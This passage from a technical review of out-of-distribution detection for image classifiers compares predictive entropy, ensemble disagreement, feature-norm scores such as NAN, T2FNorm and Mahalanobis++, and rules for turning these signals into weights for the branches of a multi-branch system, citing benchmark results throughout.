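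The main objection to entropy is that it measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. A blurred photograph may be hard to classify because it could show either a cat or a dog. This ambiguity is called aleatoric uncertainty. A sharp photograph of a duck is not ambiguous, but branch A has never learned ducks, and this lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish the two by whether more data would reduce them. Training on ducks would remove the branch's ignorance of ducks, but no number of extra photographs would settle what the blurred one shows.

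Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that entropy and similar scores measure uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, not whether it belongs to any of them. Detectors that use these scores can therefore flag images of known classes and miss images of unseen ones. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, contain objects from more than one class, which gives a network good reason to be uncertain. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on only two CIFAR-10 classes, automobiles and trucks. It classified many images of dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

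Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a dataset that mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that have several plausible labels. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it could take any value for pictures of clothing, which the network had not been trained on.

They then showed how this hurts the accuracy of a network that uses its own uncertainty to choose what to learn next. Starting from 20 labelled digits, the network repeatedly picked the five images it was least certain about and received labels for them. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy peaked at about 50% when the network picked by entropy, but reached 70% with 240 labelled digits when it picked images whose feature vectors lay far from those of the training images. Entropy probably did worse because it kept selecting ambiguous digits, from which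 the network learned little.

The objection matters more when more of a branch's own images are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues note that standard test collections contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy there usually indicates an unfamiliar image. That explains how entropy can fail on their mixed digits and still reach an AUROC of 0.944 on house numbers. Entropy is less likely to work as well for a branch that has to distinguish easily confused classes, such as similar skin lesions.

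### Disagreement between several models

One reply to the objection is to train several models on the same classes, starting from different random weights, and compare their answers. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives a combined prediction, whose entropy splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of model. It is zero when all models give the same probabilities.

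Suppose two models have both learned cat and dog. For the blurred photograph, both models give each class 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and so does each model's own prediction, so the disagreement is zero. For the duck, one model gives cat 99% and the other gives dog 99%. The average prediction is still 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.056. The remaining 0.637 nats are disagreement between the models.

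The example also shows why a single model's entropy can mislead. Either model alone would give the duck a lower entropy than the blurred photograph. Mukhoti and colleagues proved more generally that if two images have the same entropy after the models' predictions are averaged, the image with more disagreement must have the lower average entropy across the individual models, so at least one model must give it a lower entropy. They conclude that where disagreement is a good sign of unfamiliarity, the entropy of a single model may not be. The proof doesn't show how many models get the order wrong, so single-model entropy could still work much of the time.

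Their results with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, given as AUROC, show how much several models help:

| Unfamiliar images | One network, entropy | Five networks, entropy of the average | Five networks, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 |

Most of the improvement came from averaging. Isolating the disagreement helped further only on Tiny ImageNet, which is consistent with these collections containing little ambiguity. A harder test used ImageNet for the known classes and ImageNet-O, a collection of images from other classes, for the unfamiliar ones. A single ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.507. With three networks, the entropy of the average reached 0.512 and disagreement reached 0.555, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

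Li and colleagues doubt that disagreement is the right quantity to measure. They argue that with enough training data, models that fit the data will come to agree, even though unseen classes will still exist. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation to represent the range of final layers compatible with the data. As the training set grew, that range narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single model. But this experiment kept the features fixed. Separately trained networks can also learn different features, so their disagreement may last longer.

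Branches with different class lists do not form such a group. Branches A and B have no class in common, so they disagree about every image. Measuring disagreement for branch A requires several versions of branch A, which multiplies the computation.

In *Know Where To Drop Your Weights*, Kamath, Gnaneshwar and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) tried a substitute that needs less computation. They ran one network 25 times, randomly disabling some of its weights each time, and repeated only the later layers to save computation. Depending on the settings, the average entropy was 0.13 to 0.22 nats for CIFAR-10 images and 0.70 to 0.77 for house numbers. The difference was useful for telling them apart, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90. But the average for house numbers was only about a third of the ten-class maximum, log K = 2.30, and about the same as for a tie between two classes. A threshold near log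 K would miss most of them, so a sensible threshold has to be based on the entropy of the branch's own images.

### Entropy when the network adapts in use

Test-time adaptation updates a trained network using the unlabelled images it receives after deployment, for example to cope with blur or noise. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions. If some of the images belong to unknown classes, this adjustment can also make the network more confident about them.

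Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured how well entropy separates known from unknown classes when images are corrupted. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to CIFAR-10 images and mixed them with an equal number of corrupted images from unknown classes. The unknown images were house numbers in one test and CIFAR-100 images in another. The network rejected any image whose prediction had entropy above a threshold.

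Li and Shelhamer chose the threshold that gave the best average of two figures: the share of known images that the network accepted and classified correctly, and the share of unknown images it rejected. Rejecting everything would score 50%. Besides Tent, they tested methods that try to avoid learning from unreliable images:

| Method | House numbers: known correct | House numbers: unknown rejected | House numbers: average | CIFAR-100: average |
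|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoTTA | 73.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| Tent | 70.2% | 59.8% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| OSTTA | 69.4% | 65.2% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| SAR | 66.1% | 78.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| UniEnt | 65.2% | 89.5% | 77.4% | 74.5% |

For most methods, unknown images did not clearly outnumber known ones even at high entropy, so no threshold could separate them well. UniEnt did best, probably because it lowers the entropy of images it classifies as known and raises the entropy of the others. Every method lost accuracy on known images when it rejected more unknown ones. With a threshold that favoured known images, Tent classified 85.3% of them correctly but rejected almost no unknown ones. Using MSP did not solve this problem, since its best average for Tent on house numbers was 62.0%.

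Adaptation itself causes some of the trouble. On house numbers, the overall detection AUROC was 0.779 before adaptation and 0.700 after Tent. In a test on ImageNet with unknown images in separate batches, updating lowered the loss by an average of 0.018 for unknown images and 0.004 for known ones, so the network was becoming more confident about classes it had never learned. A fixed branch avoids this but may still be affected by the corruption, which probably raises the entropy of known images too. Even before adaptation, the AUROC was well below the 0.944 that Mukhoti and colleagues measured on clean images with the same type of network. These results are a reason to be cautious about any system that chooses the branch with the lowest entropy, particularly if its branches keep learning in use.

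### Entropy of hidden activations

Some detection methods use the word "entropy" for a different quantity. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, compute it from the activations inside a network and do not use the predicted probabilities at all. Their network consists of a series of blocks, or groups of layers. If B₁ is the output of one block and B₂ the output of the next, the score is the conditional entropy

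H(B₁ | B₂) = H(B₁, B₂) − H(B₂)

This is the uncertainty that remains about the second block's input once its output is known. Yang and colleagues use it to measure how much the block changes the information passing through it, and expect the change to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. They choose the block without using real unfamiliar images. Instead, they cut training images into nine squares, shuffle the squares, and choose the block where the scores of the shuffled and original images differ most.

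With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a WideResNet-28 network, EOOD had an average FPR95 of 21.8%, compared with 28.2% for the energy score and 39.8% for MSP. On ImageNet with an older network, VGG-16, its average AUROC of 0.773 was below the energy score's 0.807. The comparison did not include predictive entropy, so these figures are not evidence for or against it. Predictive entropy and EOOD can also give opposite results for the same image, because a branch can assign 99% probability to a class while the activations in an earlier block are unlike those for any training image.

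## Why do unfamiliar inputs often have a smaller feature norm, and when do they not?

A branch computes its logits from its feature vector, so the length of that vector can contain information that is missing from the probabilities, and hence from the entropy. In many small image networks, unfamiliar images have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, but in some larger networks this pattern disappears or reverses.

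### Length and direction

Let f be the feature vector and w_k the final layer's weights for class k. Leaving out the constant that the layer adds, the logit for class k is

z_k = w_k · f = ‖w_k‖ ‖f‖ cos θ_k

Here ‖ ‖ is the L2 norm and θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to explain why ordinary training produces long feature vectors. Lengthening f scales up the logits, which training rewards. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) interprets the direction of f as how well the features agree with each class, and its length as the network's overall confidence.

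Softmax mixes the two. For two classes whose weight vectors both have length 1, the probabilities depend only on ‖f‖ (cos θ₁ − cos θ₂), so very different feature vectors can give the same answer:

| Feature norm (L2) | cos θ₁ | cos θ₂ | Logits | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4, 1 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5, 2 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 7, 4 | 0.953 |

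The first vector is short but points clearly towards class 1. The third is four times as long and hardly favours either class. All three have the same entropy, but their norms differ.

The final layer also discards much of the information in the feature vector f. Suppose branch A (cat, dog) has 512 features. Its probabilities depend on a single number, the dot product of f with the difference between the cat and dog weights. Adding a vector perpendicular to that difference can change the norm of f but not the probabilities. The norm may therefore be most useful in branches with very few classes, where entropy gives no information beyond the largest probability. But the norm can also vary for reasons unrelated to the branch's classes.

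### An early observation

Bendale and Boult noticed in 2016 that an unfamiliar kind of shark can produce a familiar pattern of activity, only weaker. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) reported the effect for the L2 norm of the features that feed into the logits. They plotted each image as a point using LeNet++, a small network that can describe an image with two features. After training it on handwritten digits, they showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The characters often lay closer to the origin than the digits.

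The two groups' norms still overlapped considerably, so in this experiment the norm gave some indication of which group an input belonged to, but not a reliable one. The classifier also gave most of the characters a high probability of being some digit.

Dhamija and colleagues also showed that if the final layer adds no constants, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, so all classes get equal probabilities and entropy reaches its maximum. High entropy doesn't imply a small norm, however, because a long feature vector at right angles to every class's weights also gives equal probabilities. A norm that is small but not zero also doesn't guarantee high entropy.

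### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis is one explanation for the small norms. In training, a network learns feature detectors that respond to patterns useful for recognizing its classes. For branch A, these patterns might include whiskers or the shape of an ear. A duck has fewer of them, so fewer detectors respond strongly and the feature vector is shorter. On this account, the norm is low because cat and dog features are missing, not because the network has detected anything new about ducks.

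In the paper that proposed the hypothesis, a network was trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. On average, an image from a known class activated about ten features above 1, and an image from the other four classes activated about six.

They then checked whether the missing features described the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including boats, dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including buses and cats. In photographs of the known kinds, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. Any feature that this weakened must have depended on the object. These object features also mattered most for unseen classes. In the unseen image with the lowest maximum logit, the features that normally indicate an object and raise its logit responded weakly. This lowered the maximum logit by 6.23 compared with the average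 for the predicted class, while all other features together lowered it by 1.29. Across all 857 unseen images, the object features that normally raise the logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit.

The blurring experiment directly explains only low maximum logits. The maximum logit depends on the weights of one class, while the norm counts every feature equally. The number of active features is the most direct evidence about the norm.

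If detection depends on missing features, hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. Blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC of the maximum logit, from 0.671 to 0.540. Learning more features should also improve detection, because an unseen class would then lack more of them. In a test with ten known and ten unseen classes from CIFAR-100, training on the other 80 classes as well, while still scoring only the ten known ones, raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. For branches on a shared network, this suggests that the variety of classes used to train the shared part may matter as much as the classes the branch itself has learned.

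The same reasoning implies that feature norm will fail to detect some unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of a cat beside a duck contains all the usual cat features, so its norm should stay high. The norm may also stay high for an unseen object made up of familiar features.

### A classifier hidden in the norm

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues looked for a mathematical explanation of the gap in feature norm between familiar and unfamiliar images. They did not accept that it arises only because cross-entropy lengthens the feature vectors of familiar images. When they trained a network with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, feature norms fell overall but the gap remained.

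Their argument concerns the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute activations. It is easiest to follow for the last hidden layer of a network with ReLU units, whose activations are never negative, and with no added constants. The final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of these activations. Park and colleagues replace every weight with its sign, +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. This gives a cruder classifier, which they call hidden because nobody trained it directly. Its logit for class k is

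h_k = (activations with sign +1 for k) − (activations with sign −1 for k)

where each bracket stands for a sum. The L1 norm adds the two sums instead of subtracting one from the other, so

‖a‖₁ − h_k = 2 × (activations with sign −1 for k)

The norm is therefore at least as large as every hidden logit. It equals the hidden logit for class k when every active unit has a positive weight for that class.

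Suppose a photograph of a cat produces activations of 3, 2, 0 and 1, and the signs for cat are +, +, − and −. The L1 norm is 6 and the hidden logit for cat is 3 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 4. The gap of 2 is twice the activation of the fourth unit, which has a negative sign for cat. If further training switches that unit off for cats, the norm and the hidden logit both become 5.

The theorem assumes that, for every training image, training has made the activations point closely enough along the weights of the correct class and far enough away from those of the other classes. Replacing the weights with their signs then does not change the predicted class, and the L1 norm approaches the largest hidden logit, so the norm acts as a measure of a classifier's confidence. The argument extends to earlier layers because the logits are also weighted sums of those layers' activations, although the weights then depend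 on the image.

Park and colleagues checked this with a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident, and the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit shrank.

The final step of the argument is that an unfamiliar input with a small enough maximum hidden logit has a smaller norm than any familiar input. This requires the norm and the maximum hidden logit to stay close for the unfamiliar input too, which training on familiar images does not ensure. Suppose an image activates one unit that counts for cat and against dog, and another that counts for dog and against cat, both with a strength of 3. The hidden logits for cat and dog are both 0, but the L1 norm is 6. An animal with some cat features and some dog features could therefore have a large norm even though the hidden classifier favours neither class.

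The theorem also assumes that the hidden classifier has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but that classifier may be overconfident, like an ordinary one. The proof therefore explains why the norm behaves like a confidence score, but it can't guarantee that an unfamiliar input will have a small norm.

### Does it matter what the labels mean?

The theorem does not require the labels to be meaningful. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes. For each scheme, they measured how well the L1 norm of the last hidden layer separated CIFAR-10 images from six unfamiliar collections. They did this once with the training images and once with CIFAR-10 images the network had not seen.

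| Labels used in training | Separates unfamiliar images from training images? | Carries over to new images of the known classes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, with altered copies sharing its label | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, without altered copies | Yes | No |
| One of two labels at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | Nothing to carry over |

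Even a network trained on random labels produced larger norms for its training images than for other images. To fit the labels, it had to learn features that told the training images apart, and these features responded less to other images. But giving cats different random labels doesn't train the network to detect what cats have in common, so a new image of a cat need not produce a large norm. New images related to the training images produced larger norms only when the training images that shared a label were themselves related, as images of the same kind of object or altered copies of one photograph.

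Park and colleagues also found that detection improved when each hidden unit's on/off state varied more across images. They measured this variation by the state's entropy, which is unrelated to the entropy of the branch's prediction. When every training image had the same label, the network could fit the labels without its units responding differently to different images, and this entropy stayed low.

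The last row of the table matters for a branch that has only one class, like the owners in FedCC's hardest test. Ordinary training gives such a branch no classes to distinguish, so its norm is unlikely to be informative. Treating each image as its own class may avoid this problem. Park and colleagues trained a network this way on a single CIFAR-10 class and used the other nine as unfamiliar inputs. A modified version of the norm reached an average AUROC of 0.937.

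### Counting the active units

This modified version is the negative-aware norm, or NAN. It addresses something the L1 norm misses. A high hidden logit requires the units that count for a class to be strongly active and those that count against it to be inactive. An inactive ReLU unit adds nothing to the sum, however strongly the network suppressed it. To bring this information back, NAN divides the L1 norm by the number of active units:

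NAN = ‖a‖₁ / (number of activations above zero)

With ReLU units, this is the average strength of the units that are on. Consider two images on a layer with six units:

| Activations | L1 norm | L2 norm | Active units | NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 8.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 4.9 | 6 | 2 |

The first image strongly activates a few units, and the second weakly activates every unit. Their L1 norms are equal, but NAN is three times as high for the first. The L2 norm is also higher for the first image, because squaring gives large activations more weight. Results for one norm therefore may not hold for the other.

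Park and colleagues found that familiar images have fewer active units than unfamiliar ones, where NAN counts every unit with a response above zero as active. The evidence for the familiarity hypothesis is instead based on counts of strong responses, which are higher for familiar images. Both findings can hold if familiar images activate a few units strongly while unfamiliar ones activate many units weakly.

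Removing the division shows how much it contributes. Both scores use the last hidden layer:

| Known classes | Plain L1 norm: AUROC | Plain L1 norm: FPR95 | NAN: AUROC | NAN: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 43.00% | 0.949 | 30.10% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.580 | 95.22% | 0.923 | 31.59% |

The plain norm was useful by itself on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was barely better than guessing, with an FPR95 close to the 95% expected from random guesses. Nearly all the useful information on ImageNet came from the number of active units.

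The two rows differ in more than the number of classes. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Park and colleagues added the classification layer afterwards, without changing the features. This kind of training, rather than the larger number of classes, may explain why the plain norm failed. Either way, a good result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the plain norm will work elsewhere.

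NAN also did fairly well on unfamiliar images that resemble the known ones, which is the more relevant test for a class from another branch. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, NAN's AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.880 for the largest softmax probability and 0.816 for the energy score. But its FPR95 was 44.8%.

Textures were its main weakness. On the ImageNet network, NAN had the best average of the scores tested, yet it did worse than distance-based methods on close-up photographs of surfaces:

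| Score | Textures: AUROC | Textures: FPR95 | Average over four collections: AUROC | Average over four collections: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAN | 0.881 | 43.46% | 0.923 | 31.59% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.955 | 15.02% | 0.902 | 46.34% |
| SSD | 0.970 | 11.63% | 0.910 | 42.92% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training features. SSD uses a similar distance but groups the training images without class labels. Park and colleagues attribute NAN's weakness to its being a form of classifier confidence, which can be high for images very unlike the training data. A picture of a woven fabric may strongly activate a few texture detectors even though it contains no known object. The Mahalanobis distance is large whenever the combination of features is unusual.

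The two kinds of score can therefore complement each other. Dividing the SSD distance by NAN gives an image a higher unfamiliarity score if it is far from the training features or has weak activations. This lowered average FPR95 to 27.51%.

Park and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18's last hidden layer from 8 to 4,096 units. NAN tended to improve as the layer widened, and it was less sensitive to width than the plain L1 norm. A branch with a very small feature layer may therefore have a weaker signal.

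### Which layer to measure

The feature norm sometimes separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones better in an earlier layer than in the last. Yu and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block of layers, so their norms there were hard to tell from those of familiar images. The norms from one block earlier separated the two groups much better.

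Their measure differs from the one Park and colleagues used. A block produces a stack of grids, called channels, each showing where in the image one feature appears. To compute their score, they set negative values in each channel to zero, take the channel's L2 norm over all positions, and average the norms over the channels. This difference may partly explain why Park and colleagues got a useful signal from the last hidden layer of the same type of network on the same dataset.

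To choose a block without using unfamiliar images, Yu and colleagues compare each training image with a copy that has been cut into pieces and shuffled, as EOOD does. Shuffling destroys the object but keeps much of the fine detail. For each block, they divide the original image's norm by the shuffled image's norm, average this ratio over the training set, and select the block with the highest average. If a photograph of a cat has a norm of 12 in one block and its shuffled copy has a norm of 10, the ratio is 1.2. If the norms in another block are 9 and 5, the ratio is 1.8, so the second block is better even though its norms are smaller.

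The selected block varied from one network to another:

| Network and known classes | Selected block | Feature norm: average FPR95 | Energy score: average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 25.67% | 29.66% |
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 13.53% | 28.65% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Third to last | 39.34% | 46.46% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Second to last | 35.45% | 58.41% |
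| VGG16, ImageNet | Last | 27.55% | 53.53% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | Last | 35.64% | 61.61% |

The good averages hide large differences between datasets. For the ResNet-18, the norm's FPR95 was 7.13% on house numbers and 62.54% on photographs of places. The energy score did much worse than the norm on house numbers (30.47%) but much better on places (43.67%).

Yu and colleagues explain this by how much visual detail the images contain. Early layers respond to edges, so a busy image produces large norms there whatever it shows. Deeper layers respond to more abstract patterns, which an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain. House numbers have little detail and produce low norms in nearly every block. Photographs of places are about as detailed as CIFAR-10 images, so only the norms in deeper layers can separate the two. This makes an other-branch class from the same dataset harder to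 detect, since images of ducks and cats probably contain about the same amount of detail. Because the norm depends on detail, a poor photograph of a known class can also have a low norm.

Yu and colleagues argue that the order of operations inside a standard ResNet block can enlarge the norms of detailed unfamiliar images. Each block filters the image, applies batch normalization, and then adds the result to the block's original input. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using averages from the training data. When they moved it before the filters in a ResNet-18, average FPR95 fell from 25.67% to 21.03%. FPR95 fell from 62.54% to 49.30% on places but rose from 31.18% to 36.89% on textures.

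They also combined two blocks by keeping the direction of the last block's feature vector and replacing its norm with the selected block's norm, then computed the logits as usual. For the ResNet-18, this lowered the FPR95 of the largest softmax probability from 50.63% to 35.56%. Only the norm had changed, so the improvement came from replacing an unhelpful norm.

### Training with normalized features

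Training can also be changed to widen the gap between the norms. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, do for the feature vector what LogitNorm does for the logits. During training, they divide each feature vector by its own L2 norm and by a constant τ before the final layer:

f → f / (τ ‖f‖)

With τ set to 0.1, every feature vector entering the final layer has a length of 10. The method uses these normalized features to predict a class, but it uses f / τ, which keeps the differences in length, to judge whether an image is familiar.

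The effect on the last layer before the logits was large. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average L2 norms were:

| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

These lengths affect the softmax probabilities when the final layer receives f / τ. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image have features pointing in the same direction, and each unit of length adds 0.6 to the gap between two logits. With T2FNorm's average norms, the scaled lengths are 9 and 1.5. The gaps are then 5.4 and 0.9, which give the familiar image a probability of 0.996 and the unfamiliar one 0.71.

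With the largest softmax probability as the score, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 53.4% after ordinary training, 22.1% after LogitNorm and 19.7% after T2FNorm. The T2FNorm figure rose to 48.66% when Regmi and colleagues kept the normalization on while scoring. Because the network was the same in both cases, this is strong evidence that most of the improvement comes from the length of the feature vector. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

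The cause of the gap is less clear, since the training loss ignores the original length of f. Regmi and colleagues suggest that the network learns to place familiar images near the surface of a sphere, while unfamiliar images fail to activate the necessary features and fall well inside it. The measured norms fit this description, but they don't explain why familiar images settle at a particular length.

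The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. FPR95 fell from 78.9% to 68.2%, so the network still accepted most of the unfamiliar images. Regmi and colleagues tested three types of network, but the known classes came only from these two sets of small images.

### Networks in which the pattern reverses

The strongest evidence against a general rule that unfamiliar inputs have smaller feature norms comes from Müller and Hein (2025). *Mahalanobis++* measured the L2 norm of the features entering the final layer of publicly available ImageNet networks, including vision transformers. It used unfamiliar images from NINCO, a collection of photographs whose classes are absent from ImageNet. In many of the networks, both with and without pretraining on a larger dataset, these photographs had larger norms than ImageNet photographs. Artificial noise images tended to have smaller norms.

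A detector that treats small norms as unfamiliar would catch the noise but tend to accept the photographs. In a network where unfamiliar photographs usually have the larger norms, its AUROC for them would be below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Müller and Hein say that the earlier findings of Park and colleagues came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. The type of network may also matter, since the theorem about the L1 norm applies to features from ReLU or a similar unit. It does not cover vision transformers, because they usually normalize their features just before the final layer.

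The varying norms also make the Mahalanobis distance less reliable, because it assumes that the features of every class have the same shape and spread. If that were true, the norms within a class would be nearly constant. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, they varied widely, both within classes and between them. Images with small norms received small distances, so they were treated as familiar whether or not they were. A norm-based detector does the opposite and treats a small norm as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

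Müller and Hein confirmed this by changing the length of the unfamiliar images' feature vectors without changing their direction. The detector flagged all of the images at twice the original length and accepted all of them at half the length and at zero.

The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its L2 norm before estimating the class averages and measuring distances, and needs no retraining. On NINCO, it lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. It improved the Mahalanobis distance in 41 of 44 networks, and average FPR95 over five collections of unfamiliar inputs fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. One of the largest improvements, from 95.5% to 44.5%, was in a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, the kind of network in which the plain L1 norm had failed.

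Cook and colleagues found a similar problem with a different detector, which estimates how densely the training features lie around a new feature vector. A perfect photograph of a cat can have a norm so large that the detector treats it as unfamiliar. Normalizing the features substantially improved detection of images very unlike the training data. Mixing the norm into a distance can therefore harm detection, and direction alone can work well, though the norm may still be useful in other ways.

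For branches, the most troubling comparison is between two vision transformers with the same architecture. Both started from the same pretrained network, but their final training on ImageNet used different learning rates and image alterations. Müller and Hein found that norms varied little in one and widely in the other:

| Final training | ImageNet accuracy | Mahalanobis: FPR95 on NINCO | Mahalanobis++: FPR95 on NINCO |
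|---|---|---|---|
| "augreg" | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| "augreg2" | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |

The slightly more accurate network had a much worse result before normalization. Two branches built on the same pretrained network could differ in the same way, so a norm that indicates an unfamiliar input in one branch may be ordinary in the other. Any system that compares their norms has to put them on a common scale first.

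Recent training methods can also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet classes with different methods, and tested 21 detectors on eight unfamiliar collections. Detection tended to improve with the network's accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further.

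Some methods that improve accuracy blend training images. MixUp averages two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods narrow the range of the features, leave fewer of them active and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that rely on particular activation patterns lost more performance than those based on distances or on statistics from several layers. The 21 detectors tested did not include the plain feature norm, so its loss in performance remains unmeasured, but it depends on the same activations.

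## How can entropy and feature norm be turned into weights for the branches?

Entropy and feature norm each describe one branch at a time. To choose a class, the whole system has to turn these values into weights that determine how much each branch's prediction counts. In general form, the two-factor split by Kim and colleagues is:

P(class j) = P(class j | group k) × P(group k)

Group k is the list of classes that branch k has learned, including class j. The second factor is the ideal weight for branch k's softmax probabilities.

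### What good weights can guarantee

The formula has only one term because Kim and colleagues assume that no image belongs to two groups, or to two classes within a group. If a class appears again in a later group, they assign it to the first. For example, if a model learns dog, cat and tiger, and then dog, computer and car, the second group contains only computer and car, and the later dog pictures count as extra data for the first group. This scheme fits federated learning less well, because two owners may have trained separate models on dogs.

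Kim and colleagues proved four theorems about this split, all using cross-entropy as the measure of error. Theorem 1 is the bound mentioned earlier. If the loss within the branch is at most ε and the loss for choosing the branch is at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Theorem 2 connects the choice of branch to OOD detection. Suppose each branch has a detector that outputs a probability q_k that the image belongs to group k. Its loss is −log q_k if the image does belong and −log(1 − q_k) if it doesn't. The first half of the theorem says that a system that chooses branches well already contains good detectors, because its probability for group k can serve as q_k. The second half goes the other way and is more useful here. It covers the familiar step of dividing each q_k by the sum of them all. If the detectors' losses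 are at most δ_k, the loss for choosing the branch is then at most

e^(δ_c) × Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k))

where c is the correct branch. Theorem 3 adds the loss within the branch, ε, to get a bound on the total. Theorem 4 is the converse. If the total loss is at most η, then there must exist a within-branch predictor, a way of choosing the branch and a set of detectors that each have a loss of at most η. Good detection is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

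The bound weakens as the number of branches grows. Suppose every detector has a loss of at most 0.05, so it gives images from its own group a probability of at least 0.951 and all other images at most 0.049. Suppose also that the loss within the branch is 0.1. The total is then at most

- 0.1 + e^0.05 × 2 × (1 − e^−0.05) ≈ 0.20 nats with two branches
- 0.1 + e^0.05 × 10 × (1 − e^−0.05) ≈ 0.61 nats with ten branches

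These losses guarantee the correct class a probability of at least 0.82 and 0.54. The bound is slightly pessimistic. In the worst case with ten branches, the correct detector outputs 0.951 and the other nine output 0.049 each, so the correct branch gets a weight of 0.951 / (0.951 + 9 × 0.049), or 0.68. Multiplying by the within-branch probability of 0.905 gives the correct class a probability of 0.62. This probability still falls as branches are added, because each one adds a small score to the sum in the denominator.

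Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems give the requirements for a good system but not a way to build one. Entropy and feature norm are candidates for the detectors, but neither is a probability that an image belongs to a group.

### From signals to weights

The simplest rule gives all the weight to the branch with the lowest entropy. Kim and colleagues name two earlier methods, HyperNet and PR-Ent, that use entropy to choose the group.

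A softer rule gives every branch some weight:

w_k = exp(−H_k / T) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / T)

H_k is the entropy of branch k's prediction and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule reduces to choosing the branch with the lowest entropy. When T is very large, the weights are nearly equal.

The theory gives a reason to keep T well below 1. The entropy of a two-class branch can't exceed log 2, so with T = 1 the value exp(−H/T) never falls below 0.5. If this were the detector's probability q_k, even an image that left the branch completely undecided would be assigned a 50% probability of belonging to it. With T = 0.1 the minimum is about 0.001. But a low temperature also makes errors worse when the wrong branch has the lower entropy.

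*OPERA* (2026), a method for combining expert models in biomedical image analysis, uses exp(γ/h) instead, where h is an average entropy and γ is 2. This formula is much more sensitive to differences between small entropies. For entropies of 0.040 and 0.365, exp(−H) makes the first weight 1.4 times the second, while exp(2/H) makes it about 10¹⁹ times the second, so almost all the weight goes to the branch with the lowest entropy. *OPERA* calls the formula a practical heuristic, chosen because it worked in tests, and doesn't claim it is optimal.

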